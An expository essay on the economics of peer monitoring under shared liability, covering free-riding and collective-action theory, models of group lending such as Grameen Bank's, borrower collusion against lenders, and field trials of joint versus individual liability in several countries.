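# The Economics of Peer Monitoring under Joint and Mutual Liability

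## Shared liability and the cost of watching a peer

Peer monitoring is the effort one member of a group makes to learn how carefully another behaves. Economists study it mostly in groups whose members must pay for one another's failures. Villagers have guaranteed each other's loans, banks have covered the debts of failed rivals, and shipowners have insured each other through clubs they own. Sometimes the law creates such a group without its members' consent, as when an American court makes one company pay to clean up a dump that many companies used.

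Shared liability appeals to lenders, insurers and regulators because they often cannot tell careful parties from careless ones, while those parties' neighbours, rivals or partners often can. Peers who stand to lose money have a reason to monitor each other, but they also have a reason to leave the monitoring to someone else, since whoever does it bears the expense and the whole group benefits. Some writers now propose similar arrangements for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available.

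### Who pays what

Suppose three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are equally to blame for damage of $90, and Ash has no money. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so Birch and Cedar pay $30 each and the victim goes without the remaining $30. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $90 from Birch alone. Birch may then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the excess, from the other two. Because Ash cannot pay, Birch and Cedar end up paying $45 each.

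That last step depends on the legal system. Division 7 of the German Civil Code, "More than one obligor and obligee", makes joint and several debtors share equally unless something else determines the split, and makes the others cover whatever one of them cannot pay. Some regimes set the shares by degree of fault. Others may give no right of contribution, as *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) explains, in which case Birch cannot recover anything from Cedar. Under every version, somebody has to bear the residual liability, which is the $30 that Ash owes and cannot pay. Joint and several liability moves it to Ash's peers from the victim, who would bear it under several liability.

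Mutual liability extends further because members may have to pay even if they did nothing wrong. If Ash alone caused the damage and all three firms belonged to a mutual insurer, the insurer would pay the victim. If its funds ran short, it would demand extra payments from the members, and Birch and Cedar would again pay for Ash. Joint liability is the broad term for any arrangement in which group members must pay when another member fails to pay or causes a loss.

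Lawyers use these terms less consistently. Meier's *Solidary Obligations* (2012) notes that most continental systems use the term "solidarity" where English law uses "joint (and several) liability". Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act* (1955) warns American students that the meanings of "joint" and "several" differ between jurisdictions and are sometimes contradictory.

### What sharing does to a member's own care

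Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Arnott and Stiglitz describe it as pervasive wherever risk-averse people buy insurance and nobody can perfectly monitor their efforts to avoid accidents.

Poverty can reduce care in much the same way, even without an insurance contract. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes it liable for $30,000. Such a party is judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages it may owe, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. In Shavell's model, care costs *x* and lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*, where *L* is the loss. A risk-neutral party that must pay for any accident it causes, but owns only *y*, minimises *x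 + p(x)y* instead. For example, a precaution that costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of the $100,000 accident by five percentage points prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But it saves the party with $30,000 only $1,500 in expected damages, so that party will not take it.

Insurance does not easily fix this. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the party would never have borne, so it has little reason to buy. A government can require it to buy, but in Shavell's model compulsory full cover produces efficient care only if the insurer can observe care and price it. Otherwise, the insured party takes no care at all. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, again found that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens it when they cannot.

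Another remedy in the 1986 paper is to extend liability to someone connected with the injurer, such as an employer or a parent company. Shavell argued that this reduces risk to the degree that the other party has its own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Joint liability among peers applies the same remedy to the injurer's equals instead of to a party above the injurer.

Shared liability can also weaken a member's own incentive to take care. A firm rich enough to pay for the whole loss of 100 would take the same precaution on its own, since it costs 2 and saves 5 (now in thousands). In a pool of three that splits every loss equally, the firm would save only 1.67, less than the precaution costs, so it would stop being careful. The other 3.33 would go to its two peers whenever the firm took care, which gives them a reason to watch it. (The theory of team production starts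 from a similar dilution of effort inside a firm.) This is a bad trade for a rich member because it replaces an incentive that worked with one that works only if somebody watches. A member with no assets had no such incentive to lose. Shared liability therefore makes most sense where members could not have paid anyway, or where the rule takes the careless member's own assets first and passes only the remaining liability to its peers.

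### When one peer will pay to watch

Suppose a member's failure costs 100, the failed member can pay none of it, and its solvent peers split the cost equally. Any one peer can spend 2 on monitoring, which makes the member behave better and cuts its chance of failure by five percentage points. This saves the group 5 on average, and a second monitor saves nothing more.

| Peers sharing the loss | Saving to each peer | Cost of monitoring alone | Does it pay to monitor alone? |
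|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 | No |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2 | No |

With three peers, nobody watches, even though the group would have a net gain of 3 if somebody did. Each member free-rides, leaving the costly task of watching to the others while hoping to share in the benefit.

Monitoring under shared liability is a collective good, meaning one that a group cannot withhold from any of its members. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) showed that someone will presumably provide such a good if some member's share of the group's gain exceeds the ratio of the good's total cost to that gain. Here the threshold is 2/5, so two equal peers meet the condition with shares of 1/2, but three do not because their shares are only 1/3. The largest group that meets it depends on the loss and the cost of monitoring. If the loss doubles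 to 200, or the cost of monitoring halves to 1, the threshold falls to 1/5 and even one of four equal peers would monitor alone.

Two peers can still fail to monitor, because each would rather the other did the work. If they decide separately, without knowing what the other will do, the only symmetric equilibrium has each monitoring with probability 0.2. At that probability the two choices have equal expected payoffs, since monitoring nets 0.5 for certain and waiting brings 2.5 with probability 0.2. Nobody monitors 64 per cent of the time. Two peers who talk to each other should do better. Olson cites David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, since each knows the other's mind and sees that the project fails if he drops out, whereas a thousand people could never arrange it.

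Peers also need enough assets to pay what they owe. A peer that owes 50 but owns only 30 saves 1.5 by monitoring, not 2.5, so it will not spend 2 to monitor. Heavier liability can make this worse. Kornhauser and Revesz analyse two firms that dump waste at one landfill, one of them with no assets. Under joint and several liability, the other firm faces the whole bill. If it is rich enough, it dumps less than it would if it owed only its own share. In a middle range of wealth, however, the whole bill would ruin it, so it dumps as much as if it were already insolvent, even though it would have taken care if the bill were smaller. They call this a "domino" effect. Their model covers how much care firms take themselves, not whether they monitor each other, but a peer that the shared loss would ruin anyway has just as little reason to spend money on preventing it.

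### Large members and small ones

Members rarely have equal stakes. Suppose ten peers share the loss of 100, with one bearing half and the other nine splitting the rest equally. The large peer saves 2.5 by monitoring and spends 2, for a net gain of 0.5. The other nine spend nothing and save about 0.28 each, which together is half of the total benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, adding that he meant only the disproportion and was not making a moral judgment.

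The large peer gains little from bargaining. It can threaten to stop monitoring unless the others contribute, but they know that it would lose more than any of them if it stopped.

Inequality helps the group, since ten equal peers would have had no monitor, but it still leaves too little monitoring. Suppose that spending a further 2 on monitoring would cut the chance of failure by three more percentage points. That would save the group 3, which is more than it costs, but the large peer would gain only 1.5 and so stops after the first round. Olson expected this shortfall even in small groups.

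Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the argument to military alliances, using two invented countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the simplest version of their model, once Big Atlantis has bought the defence it wants for itself, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought alone and contributes nothing. They compared the model with NATO's figures for 1964. The United States, by far the largest economy, spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 and Luxembourg 1.7. The fit is loose, since Portugal, a small economy then fighting colonial wars in Africa, spent 7.7 per cent, and American forces also had many commitments outside the alliance. Looking back on this work, Zeckhauser found the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts to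 keep the price up for everyone.

### Hiring an inspector together

Ten equal peers, none of whom would monitor alone, can all gain if they can bind themselves to share the cost of an inspector. If the inspector costs 2, each member pays 0.2 and saves 0.5, for a net gain of 0.3. But a member who drops out while the others carry on still saves 0.5 and pays nothing, and if all ten reason this way, there is no inspector. The group needs an enforceable contract, or dues that members must pay to get something else they want. Olson thought large groups could not act in their common interest without some such compulsion or separate reward.

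How the peers divide the cost of monitoring also matters. If the ten unequal peers pay in proportion to their stakes, the large peer pays 1 and each of the others pays about 0.11, which leaves everyone ahead. Olson argued that sharing added costs in the same proportion as added benefits is the only division under which members acting voluntarily buy as much of a collective good as the group should want. Under any other division, some member bears a larger share of the added cost than of the added benefit and stops contributing too early.

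An inspector who works for the group is a delegated monitor, and also needs a reason to be diligent. In *Monitoring by Peers or by Delegates*, Conning (2000) compared peer and delegated monitoring of loans. Borrowers under joint liability need incentives both to work hard on their own projects and to watch their partners. Conning found that combining these incentives has an advantage that no outside intermediary can reproduce, even when the borrowers see no more than an outsider would. Collusion among the borrowers only reduces their access to credit. Members close enough to hold one another to a promise of care may also be able to make a side contract, a private agreement that works against the lender, insurer or regulator they answer to.

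### Seeing and punishing

The example so far has assumed that a peer who spends 2 learns something and that the watched member then behaves better, but neither is automatic. *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991) deals with family and friends who help each other after a loss, on top of ordinary insurance. Their help displaces market insurance and leaves people worse off when they know no more than the insurer does, but it is beneficial when they can observe each other's effort perfectly.

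Joint liability alone may not change borrowers' effort, even in a group of two. In the model of Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, a borrower's effort sets the probability *p* that a project succeeds, and a borrower who succeeds repays the loan plus an extra amount if the partner has failed. If a project yields 8 when it succeeds, effort costs 5*p*², and the lender needs 1.2 back on average, the best probability of success is 0.8. A borrower liable only for their own loan chooses 0.6, because repayment is due only on success and so acts as a tax on it. If a successful borrower must also pay 1 for a failed partner, but the two choose their effort separately, they still choose 0.6. The lender can cut the repayment from 2 to 1.6, but each successful borrower expects to pay 0.4 for the partner, so the total is still 2. The probability rises to about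 0.7 only if they can see each other's effort and hold each other to an agreement. When monitoring is costly, Ghatak and Guinnane find that the agreement still holds if the members' sanctions are strong enough or monitoring costs are low enough.

Sanctions and monitoring can partly substitute for each other. A member who would gain 10 by cheating, and whom the others can punish with a loss of 40, will behave if the chance of discovery is above one in four. Armendáriz de Aghion (1999), in *On the design of a credit agreement with peer monitoring*, built a lending model on this logic. In her model, the best group is neither very small nor very large, because extra members share the costs and strengthen commitment, but beyond some size free-riding outweighs these benefits.

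Punishing a peer is also costly. If acting on what a peer finds adds 1 on average to the cost of monitoring, the total rises to 3, and neither of two equal peers gains from monitoring any longer. Armendáriz de Aghion asked why anyone would punish a friend or relative after a default. She answered that defaults are hard to keep secret, and that a member who covers for a defaulter also risks exclusion. Che (2002) emphasized repetition in *Joint Liability and Peer Monitoring under Group Lending*. In a single round of lending, free-riding makes group loans unattractive under a plausible condition, but borrowers who expect to deal with one another indefinitely can make credible threats. Some people will also punish free-riders at a loss to themselves, at least in laboratory experiments.

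Three questions therefore matter for any group that shares liability. Does it have few enough members, with enough at stake, that one would gain by watching the others or all would pay for an inspector? Can members see one another's conduct? Are they able and willing to punish carelessness?

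## Grameen Bank and the theory of group lending

Grameen Bank began lending in rural Bangladesh in 1976 to people who had no collateral (property a lender can seize after a default). By 1996, according to Ghatak's *Screening by the Company You Keep* (2000), it had more than two million members, most of them poor women. It charged the same interest as commercial banks. Borrowers joined small groups whose members, instead of pledging property, were liable for one another's loans.

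Ghatak and Guinnane describe Grameen's early contract. Five people from one village, all men or all women, chose one another as partners. They took training, began meeting weekly and made small savings deposits. After several weeks, two of them received loans. If those two kept up their weekly instalments and the group followed the rules, two more received loans, and so on. Each loan ran for a year. If any member defaulted, all five lost access to credit from Grameen. In group lending generally, members usually lend a struggling partner the money for an instalment so that the group can keep borrowing.

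Two funds reduced the impact of a default. One held compulsory savings, fines and a 5 per cent fee on every loan. The other came from a surcharge on interest and covered deaths, disasters and some defaults. Grameen also organised its groups into larger centres for meetings, but a group was not liable for the debts of other groups in its centre. Grameen settled on groups of five by trial and error.

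Grameen's repayment record drew economists' attention. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, cited a default rate of about 2 per cent on loans averaging 70 dollars, against 60 to 70 per cent at some other lenders. Ghatak quotes a later estimate of 7.8 per cent. Neither figure isolates the effect of joint liability, because Grameen's staff also monitored borrowers directly and promised repeat loans to those who paid. Field trials later tried to separate these effects. Armendáriz and Morduch report in *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending* (2000) that Grameen itself gave up group loans for its wealthier borrowers.

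### A cosigner for every loan

Stiglitz modelled group lending with two neighbours who borrow from the same lender. Each can put the money into a safe project or a risky one. The risky project pays more when it succeeds, but it fails more often and its average return is lower. A failed project yields nothing, so its owner repays nothing. The lender cannot see which project a borrower has chosen.

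Suppose that a loan costs the lender 100 and that borrowers care only about their average gain. The safe project returns 200 with probability 0.9, an average of 180. The risky one returns 250 with probability 0.6, an average of 150. If the lender could count on borrowers to choose the safe project, it would break even by charging 111.1. But at that price, a borrower expects to gain 80.0 from the safe project and 83.3 from the risky one, because someone who succeeds less often also repays less often. The lender foresees this and charges 166.7. Borrowers then choose the risky project and expect to gain 50 each, instead of the 80 they would expect if the lender could trust them. The lender breaks even either way, so borrowers bear the whole loss of 30 each.

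Now let each borrower cosign the other's loan, agreeing to pay 20 if their own project succeeds and the partner's fails. If both choose the safe project, this happens 9 per cent of the time and brings the lender 1.8 on average per loan. The lender can therefore cut the repayment to 109.1. At those terms, each borrower's expected gain depends on both choices:

| Borrower's project | Partner's project | Borrower expects |
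|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 80.0 |
| Risky | Safe | 83.3 |
| Safe | Risky | 74.6 |
| Risky | Risky | 79.7 |

A pair that chooses together prefers two safe projects, with a payoff of 80.0, to two risky ones, with a payoff of 79.7, and the lender breaks even. The pair prefers the safe projects only if the payment is at least about 18.5. If it were 15, the repayment would be 109.6 and the pair would choose the risky projects, which would bring each member 80.6.

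Stiglitz's own model is richer, with borrowers who dislike risk and a lender who can vary the size of the loan. Without cosigners, the lender keeps loans small, because the risky project has higher fixed costs and so becomes more tempting as loans grow. Cosigning raises the largest loan at which a pair of borrowers will still choose the safe project. It also exposes each borrower to the other's bad luck, a risk that a bank could bear more easily. Stiglitz proved that when cosigner payments are small, borrowers gain more from the larger loan than they lose from the extra risk. In this model, cosigners are valuable because they have a reason to monitor their partners, whereas lawyers and bankers had usually thought of a cosigner as extra collateral.

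### Choosing together or alone

All of this assumes that the pair decide jointly. If one borrower switches to the risky project alone and unseen, that borrower gets 83.3, a gain of 3.3, and the partner loses 5.4. The partner would therefore spend at most 5.4 on monitoring to prevent the switch.

If neither borrower can see what the other does, both switch, since the risky project pays better whatever the partner chooses. The lender then collects only 70.3 per loan and has to raise the repayment until each borrower expects 50 again. A larger cosigner payment would not help because, as in Ghatak and Guinnane's model of effort, the lower repayment cancels it out, and switching alone still brings 83.3. But a larger payment does increase the partner's loss, which doubles to 10.8 at a payment of 40, and this gives the partner more reason to watch.

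Stiglitz assumed that monitoring takes no extra effort because neighbours learn about each other by living close together. This assumption is plausible in a village but less so elsewhere. Ghatak and Guinnane mention a programme in Burkina Faso in which officials seem to have formed the groups, and some members had never met.

Stiglitz also had to explain why the two borrowers would keep an agreement. In his model, a borrower can report a partner's switch to a risky project, and the lender then takes over the project and all its returns. But a borrower who has agreed to hide two risky projects gains nothing by reporting, because the partner has time to report back. Stiglitz added that social sanctions would probably make neighbours keep their word. Since a pair can therefore agree either to choose safe projects or to conceal risky ones, the lender has to set terms under which they prefer the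 safe projects. In the example, they do so with a payment of 20 but not with one of 15.

### Borrowing round after round

In Che's model of repeated lending, credible threats can replace a joint decision. Under joint liability, a borrower can punish a partner's carelessness by being careless too. With separate loans, this would hurt only the lender.

In the example, suppose the terms stay fixed and a partner who discovers a switch responds by choosing the risky project in every later round. The borrower who switched first gains 3.3 once and then gets 79.7 a round instead of 80.0. The losses take about thirteen later rounds to outweigh the gain, so this is a weak deterrent. With a cosigner payment of 40, two risky projects would bring each borrower only 76.1, and a single later round would be enough to outweigh the gain. Heavier liability does not discourage a hidden switch in a single round,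 but it makes retaliation cost the offender more when rounds repeat.

A lender can strengthen the threat by ending the group's credit. If the offender had to go back to an individual loan worth 50, the loss would be 30 a round. Members can also expel an offender. *Group Lending Under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000), which draws on field research in Guatemala, likens a borrowing group to an evolving jury. The members insure one another against bad luck, and the fear of being expelled and losing that insurance discourages them from misusing their loans.

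These threats weaken when borrowers expect no further loans or can borrow elsewhere. Ghatak and Guinnane cite a Nepalese programme in which farmers who were able to repay withheld their instalments, particularly on what they believed was their last loan. In Malawi, many borrowers whom one programme had dropped for not repaying joined another. Lending groups also work less well in rich countries, where even poor people have other sources of credit. By the same reasoning, Grameen could undermine itself if it made its members creditworthy to other lenders.

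### Social penalties and a partner's debt

A borrower whose project succeeds may still refuse to repay. Besley and Coate (1995), in *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral*, studied this decision and found that joint liability can either raise or lower repayment. In Ghatak and Guinnane's simple version of the argument, the lender can punish a defaulter only by refusing future loans. Repaying hurts a poor borrower more than a rich one, so a borrower repays only when income is high enough.

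Suppose two borrowers each owe 100, and each will repay if the amount due is no more than a third of their income. One has earned nothing and the other has earned 700. Joint liability helps the lender in this case, because the successful borrower pays the full 200 to keep the group's access to credit. With separate loans, the lender would have received 100.

If the successful borrower has earned only 400, joint liability reduces repayment. This borrower would have repaid a separate loan of 100. Under the group contract, however, paying 100 does not preserve anyone's access to credit, and paying 200 would take half the borrower's income, so the borrower pays nothing. Whether group lending raises repayment overall depends on how often each case occurs.

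Social penalties can change whether a group repays. Suppose the partner has earned 250 instead of nothing. The partner could repay 100, but would rather default because that is more than a third of 250. With separate loans, the lender gets 100 from the borrower who earned 400 and nothing from the partner. With a group loan and no social penalties, it gets nothing from either. But if the partner fears the anger of a neighbour who is about to lose credit through no fault of their own, both may repay. Economists call what the partner stands to lose social collateral, meaning the relationships and standing that neighbours, but not the lender, can take away from a member who lets the group down. Social collateral does not help when the partner has no money to repay with.

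Neighbours can also tell more easily than a bank whether a borrower's harvest has really failed. Ghatak and Guinnane show that a lender can leave this check to the borrower's partner, who is liable for the debt, and investigate only when the whole group says it cannot pay. If two partners' projects are independent and each has a 10% chance of failing, there is only a 1% chance that both will fail.

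In Ghatak and Guinnane's version, joint liability makes no difference to two borrowers who already share all their income and decide together. They cover for each other anyway, so they repay the same amount as they would under separate loans. Stiglitz's contract, however, works because the borrowers decide jointly. The results differ because the lenders face different problems. Stiglitz's pair must choose a project that the lender cannot see, whereas Ghatak and Guinnane's pair has already earned its money and must decide whether to repay.

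Enforcement by neighbours can be brutal. Members of one group at BRAC, another large lender in Bangladesh, tore down a woman's house because she had not repaid. Ghatak and Guinnane warn that such acts may break ties that matter more than the loan. *Microfinance and markets* (2009), which extends Besley and Coate's model to a whole market, finds that social penalties reduce credit rationing and the exclusion of whole classes of borrowers but do not eliminate either. It also finds that comparing repayment rates alone favours group lending but does not predict which loans a market will offer.

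### Choosing partners by risk

The borrowers considered so far are alike, but a lender also faces borrowers whose projects differ in ways it cannot see. Ghatak (1999), in *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, showed that joint liability leads borrowers who know one another to pair with others of similar risk.

Suppose safe borrowers always have a 0.9 chance of success and risky borrowers always have a 0.6 chance, with the cosigner payment again at 20. All borrowers prefer a safe partner, but safe borrowers value one more because a borrower pays for a partner's failure only if their own project succeeds. Moving from a risky partner to a safe one is worth 5.4 to a safe borrower and 3.6 to a risky borrower, so a risky borrower cannot offer a safe one enough to pair up, even if side payments are possible. If every borrower can find a match, borrowers pair with others of their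 own type.

The same contract then costs safe and risky pairs different amounts. A successful safe borrower expects to pay 2 for the partner, and a successful risky borrower expects to pay 8. The lender in effect charges risky borrowers more without knowing who they are. This can bring back safe borrowers who had stayed away because a single interest rate made them subsidise the risky ones. Their return lowers the rate, sometimes by enough to leave even the risky borrowers better off.

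In his 2000 paper, Ghatak let the lender offer a choice of contracts. Raising the cosigner payment by 10 costs a successful borrower an average of 1 in a safe pair and 4 in a risky pair. If the lender offers to cut the repayment by 2 in exchange, safe pairs accept and risky pairs refuse, so each pair's choice of contract reveals its type.

There is some evidence that groups screen their members. Muhammad Yunus, Grameen's founder, said that members often screened one another out before settling on the final five. Ghatak also cites a survey of 87 Bangladeshi villages by McKernan, who found that unobserved traits that raised profits, such as entrepreneurial ability, were correlated with participation in Grameen. But this may only mean that abler households chose to join, and it is little evidence of who grouped with whom. Sorting also requires local knowledge. When the Full Circle Fund copied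 Grameen in Chicago, groups took six to eight months to form because members generally did not know each other at first.

Sorting weakens monitoring among the riskiest borrowers. It pairs them with partners who often fail themselves, and a partner who will often be unable to pay has less reason to keep watch.

### Side contracts against the lender

Borrowers who know a great deal about one another can also keep that information from the lender. The researcher Helen Todd, whose fieldwork in Bangladesh Ghatak and Guinnane cite, found that many Grameen loan applications deliberately misstated the purpose of the loan. Borrowers wanted to spend the money on something the bank forbade, or the local bank official wrote down a purpose that would raise no questions. "The members all know who is doing what with their loans", Todd wrote, but this knowledge, which joint liability was supposed to use,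 did not always reach the bank's management.

Laffont and Rey (2003), in *Moral Hazard, Collusion and Group Lending*, worked out what such silence costs a lender. In their model, care is a private effort that raises a project's chance of success. The borrower has no wealth to lose, so the lender can encourage care only by leaving the borrower a reward after success. Suppose care costs the borrower 9 and raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. The reward must then be at least 30, because care raises the chance of earning it by only 0.3. Since a careful borrower succeeds with probability 0.9, the lender gives up 27 on average to obtain an effort that costs the borrower 9.

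If two borrowers can see each other's effort and do not collude, the lender can pay much less by asking each to report on the other. It pays 9 to a borrower whose partner vouches for them. A borrower who instead reports that their partner was careless receives 0.75 but forfeits 1 if the partner's project succeeds. Reporting a careful partner as careless loses the borrower 0.15 on average, while reporting a careless one gains 0.15, so both borrowers tell the truth. The lender gets careful borrowers for 9 each and does not need joint liability.

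This scheme fails if the borrowers collude, because both can take no care, vouch for each other, and still collect 9 each. Laffont and Rey show that if borrowers can collude perfectly, the lender's best contract ignores reports and pays each borrower only when both projects succeed. In the example, a reward of 20 each is just enough to make care worthwhile for the pair, since a careful pair receives it with probability 0.81 and a careless pair with probability 0.36. The lender then gives up 16.2 per borrower on average, compared with 27 under separate loans and 9 with honest reports. Collusion therefore reduces the lender's gain from what borrowers know about each other but does not eliminate it.

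Laffont and Rey show that borrowers can collude with the help of an outsider who knows nothing about their efforts. The outsider enforces their side contract by collecting whatever the lender pays them and dividing it according to their reports on each other. The lender used the same method to get honest reports, and it works equally well for enforcing collusion.

Collusion can also prevent a lender from distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. Laffont and N'Guessan (1999), in *Group Lending with Adverse Selection*, considered a monopoly lender facing good borrowers, who always succeed, and bad ones, who often fail. Suppose that bad borrowers succeed half the time, that success yields 100, and that anyone could earn 10 by doing something else. The lender charges each member of a good pair 90. It cannot charge members of a bad pair less than 90 each when both succeed, or good pairs would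 pose as bad. It makes the loan worth taking for a bad pair by cutting the repayment to 70 for a successful borrower whose partner fails. Good pairs cannot gain from this discount because neither partner ever fails.

A good borrower and a bad one can exploit this contract by posing as two bad ones. The good borrower then expects 20, because half the time the partner fails and the discount applies. The bad borrower expects only 5 and would refuse unless the good one made up the difference. Together they expect 25, compared with 20 in separate pairs, so a side payment can leave both better off. Ghatak's borrowers could also make side payments, but they still sorted by risk because his contract makes a borrower owe more when the partner fails. Under this contract the borrower owes less, so good borrowers seek out bad ones. Laffont and N'Guessan found that the best contract that withstands this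 collusion still does better than separate loans but lets the mixed pair keep its extra gain.

Laffont (2003), in *Collusion and group lending with adverse selection*, reached a similar conclusion for neighbours whose projects tend to be of similar quality. Contracts based on what borrowers report about themselves can do better than group loans unless the borrowers collude. With collusion, a group contract, which depends only on whether projects succeed, can become the best of the simple options. But in his main model that contract charges a successful borrower more when the partner also succeeds, the reverse of Grameen's rule. He concluded that the case for Grameen's rule probably rests on moral hazard or enforcement rather than sorting.

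### Rewarding members for reporting

*Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* (Rai and Sjöström, 2004) models neighbours who know how one another's projects turned out but cannot write complete insurance contracts, so a lucky borrower may refuse to help an unlucky one. Rai and Sjöström found that an efficient lending scheme in this setting must have borrowers report on each other. Reporting gives the unlucky borrower more bargaining power, and the scheme still works if the two collude against the bank.

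Suppose one borrower's crop has failed and the partner could cover the debt but refuses. If the lender treats the first borrower more leniently for reporting the refusal, and the partner more harshly, the partner has a reason to pay before being reported. *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* also concludes that joint liability without such reports is not efficient, and that any case for joint liability must depend on limits to what borrowers can promise each other. Borrowers who could enforce any promise would insure each other under separate loans.

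Laffont and Rey found that reports do not help prevent collusion because their borrowers can enforce any side contract. The value of reporting therefore depends largely on whether members can enforce an agreement to stay silent. In Stiglitz's model they can, because a borrower who reports a partner can expect to be reported in return. A lender could try to undermine that agreement by exempting whoever reports first from the penalty and paying them a reward. But neighbours may shun an informer, in which case social collateral helps enforce silence instead of repayment. The reward also has to be smaller than the penalty on the partner, or the two could stage a report and split the proceeds.

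## Field trials of group lending and the lenders' retreat

Grameen's repayment record cannot show how much joint liability contributed, and comparing lenders does not settle the question, because lenders choose contracts to suit their borrowers. A cleaner test became possible in 2004, when the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines agreed to change its liability rule in some places but not others. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two randomised trials at the bank.

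### Removing liability from existing groups

The bank lent to women with small businesses on the island of Leyte. A first loan was between 1,000 and 5,000 pesos (roughly 18 to 90 dollars). Borrowers repaid weekly at a village lending centre, where they formed groups of five. If a member fell behind, her group had to cover the missed payments, and if the group could not, the whole centre had to.

All 169 centres on the island took part. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank converted 80 randomly chosen centres to individual liability. Their members still met and paid together every week, but they no longer had to cover one another's debts or cosign loans. Researchers often saw groups clap when they heard about the change.

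Existing borrowers had all joined under group liability and did not expect the change, so peers had screened the members of both sets of centres in the same way. Any later difference in their repayment would have to come from how they behaved after joining.

By May 2007, almost three years after the first conversions, repayment had not worsened. Existing borrowers had left an average of 0.2 per cent of their balance unpaid when a loan fell due, and the estimated effect of conversion was -0.1 percentage points, give or take 0.2. Later loans were smaller in the converted centres, which could have hidden a rise in default, but default did not rise on loans already under way at conversion either. The trial measured less precisely how many borrowers still owed something 30 days after the due date. The average was 3.1 per cent, and the margin of error on the effect of conversion was 2.2 points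 either way, so the trial could have missed a large proportional increase.

Members of converted centres knew less about one another's repayments. In a November 2005 survey, they were less accurate about how many instalments other members had missed. Newer members were also worse at predicting who would miss a payment in the next three months, by about six percentage points against an average of 78 per cent. Some of this difference may mean little, since people tend to remember a missed instalment they had to help pay. The lost knowledge also concerned payments, whereas Stiglitz's cosigners were supposed to watch how their partners used the money. Members knew as much as before about what businesses the others ran.

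Conversion added nearly three active borrowers per centre, compared with an average of 15, but loans were smaller, so the bank lent no more in total. New members of converted centres reported fewer weeks in which they had struggled to pay, which suggests that the risk of paying for others had kept some reliable borrowers away.

Borrowers with weak ties to the rest of their centre had more trouble repaying after conversion than similar borrowers who remained under group liability, perhaps because they had less standing to lose. Evidence from Peru also suggests that ties matter. Karlan's *Social Connections and Group Banking* studied groups that had formed almost at random at the lender FINCA-Peru. Members who lived closer together or were culturally similar repaid more. Relationships deteriorated after a default, but members had monitored one another well enough to know whom to punish.

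### What the bank and the meetings still did

The Leyte trial suggests that joint liability made members monitor one another more closely, and that the bank could recover its loans without this extra monitoring. But much of the peer pressure remained after the conversion to individual liability. Members still paid in front of their neighbours, who could see who was short of money and might later refuse to lend to them privately. *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement* (2008), an early summary, therefore goes too far in concluding that banks can monitor and enforce loans just as well as peers.

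Bank staff also took over some of the enforcement. When researchers asked current members why others had left, those in converted centres were less likely to report that peers had forced someone out and more likely to report that a credit officer had. Officers' diaries for one week in January 2006 showed no extra time spent in converted centres, so the officers' added role may have cost the bank little.

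Before the conversion, the bank already gave new loans to members in good standing while others in their group were in default, so the switch to individual liability changed less than the written contract implied. Giné and Karlan add that monitoring may matter only in extreme circumstances, which may not have arisen often enough in three years to affect the averages.

Their other trial began with new borrowers. As the bank expanded, it randomly assigned 124 villages to group liability (43), individual liability (41) or a phased contract (40), in which borrowers were liable for one another only during their first loan. Repayment again did not differ significantly among the three contracts.

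However, the bank opened centres in only 68 of these villages: 27 with group liability, 23 with individual liability and 18 with the phased contract. Some credit officers were unwilling to lend without guarantors in particular areas. If they avoided the riskiest villages when they could not rely on group liability, the villages under each contract were no longer comparable. Officers also spent about 90 minutes more a week collecting repayments at each individual-liability centre, when the average was 108 minutes. In these villages, joint liability may therefore have saved the bank work that its default figures did not measure.

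### Lenders that added liability

Saath, a non-profit lender in the slums of Ahmedabad in India, made the opposite change in November 2007, from individual to group loans. Borrowers could take out group loans once their individual loans ended, so when each borrower moved to joint liability depended on when the old loan happened to end. Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, found that under joint liability the same borrower was 11 per cent less likely to miss a monthly instalment and 20 per cent less likely to miss a compulsory savings deposit.

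At the same time, loans became larger, which gave borrowers more reason to protect their access to credit, and group leaders began collecting the payments. Giné and Karlan point out that the interest rate and instalment amounts changed too.

A later switch in Pakistan avoided most of these problems. In February 2011, the lender Akhuwat introduced joint liability without changing the size, length or repayment schedule of its loans, and without requiring group meetings. Mahmud (2015), in *Repaying Microcredit Loans*, followed borrowers in Lahore who held an individual loan at the time and then took out a joint one. In any given month, they were about 40% less likely to miss a payment under joint liability. Borrowers whose individual loans had longer to run had more time to find partners, more often chose people they already knew, and paid more reliably. The study leaves out anyone who could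 not find partners or did not borrow again.

*Group lending or individual lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial in rural Mongolia that found no significant difference in repayment between group and individual loans. Only the group loans increased food consumption and the number of women running businesses, so repayment rates may not reflect everything borrowers gain from a contract.

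| Lender | How liability changed | What else differed | Repayment under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bank, existing centres | Removed at random | Group savings moved to personal accounts | No different |
| Green Bank, new villages | Assigned at random | Officers stayed out of some villages | No different |
| Mongolian lender | Assigned at random | Individual loans required collateral | No different |
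| Saath, India | Added for all new loans | Larger loans, new payment method | 11% less likely to miss an instalment |
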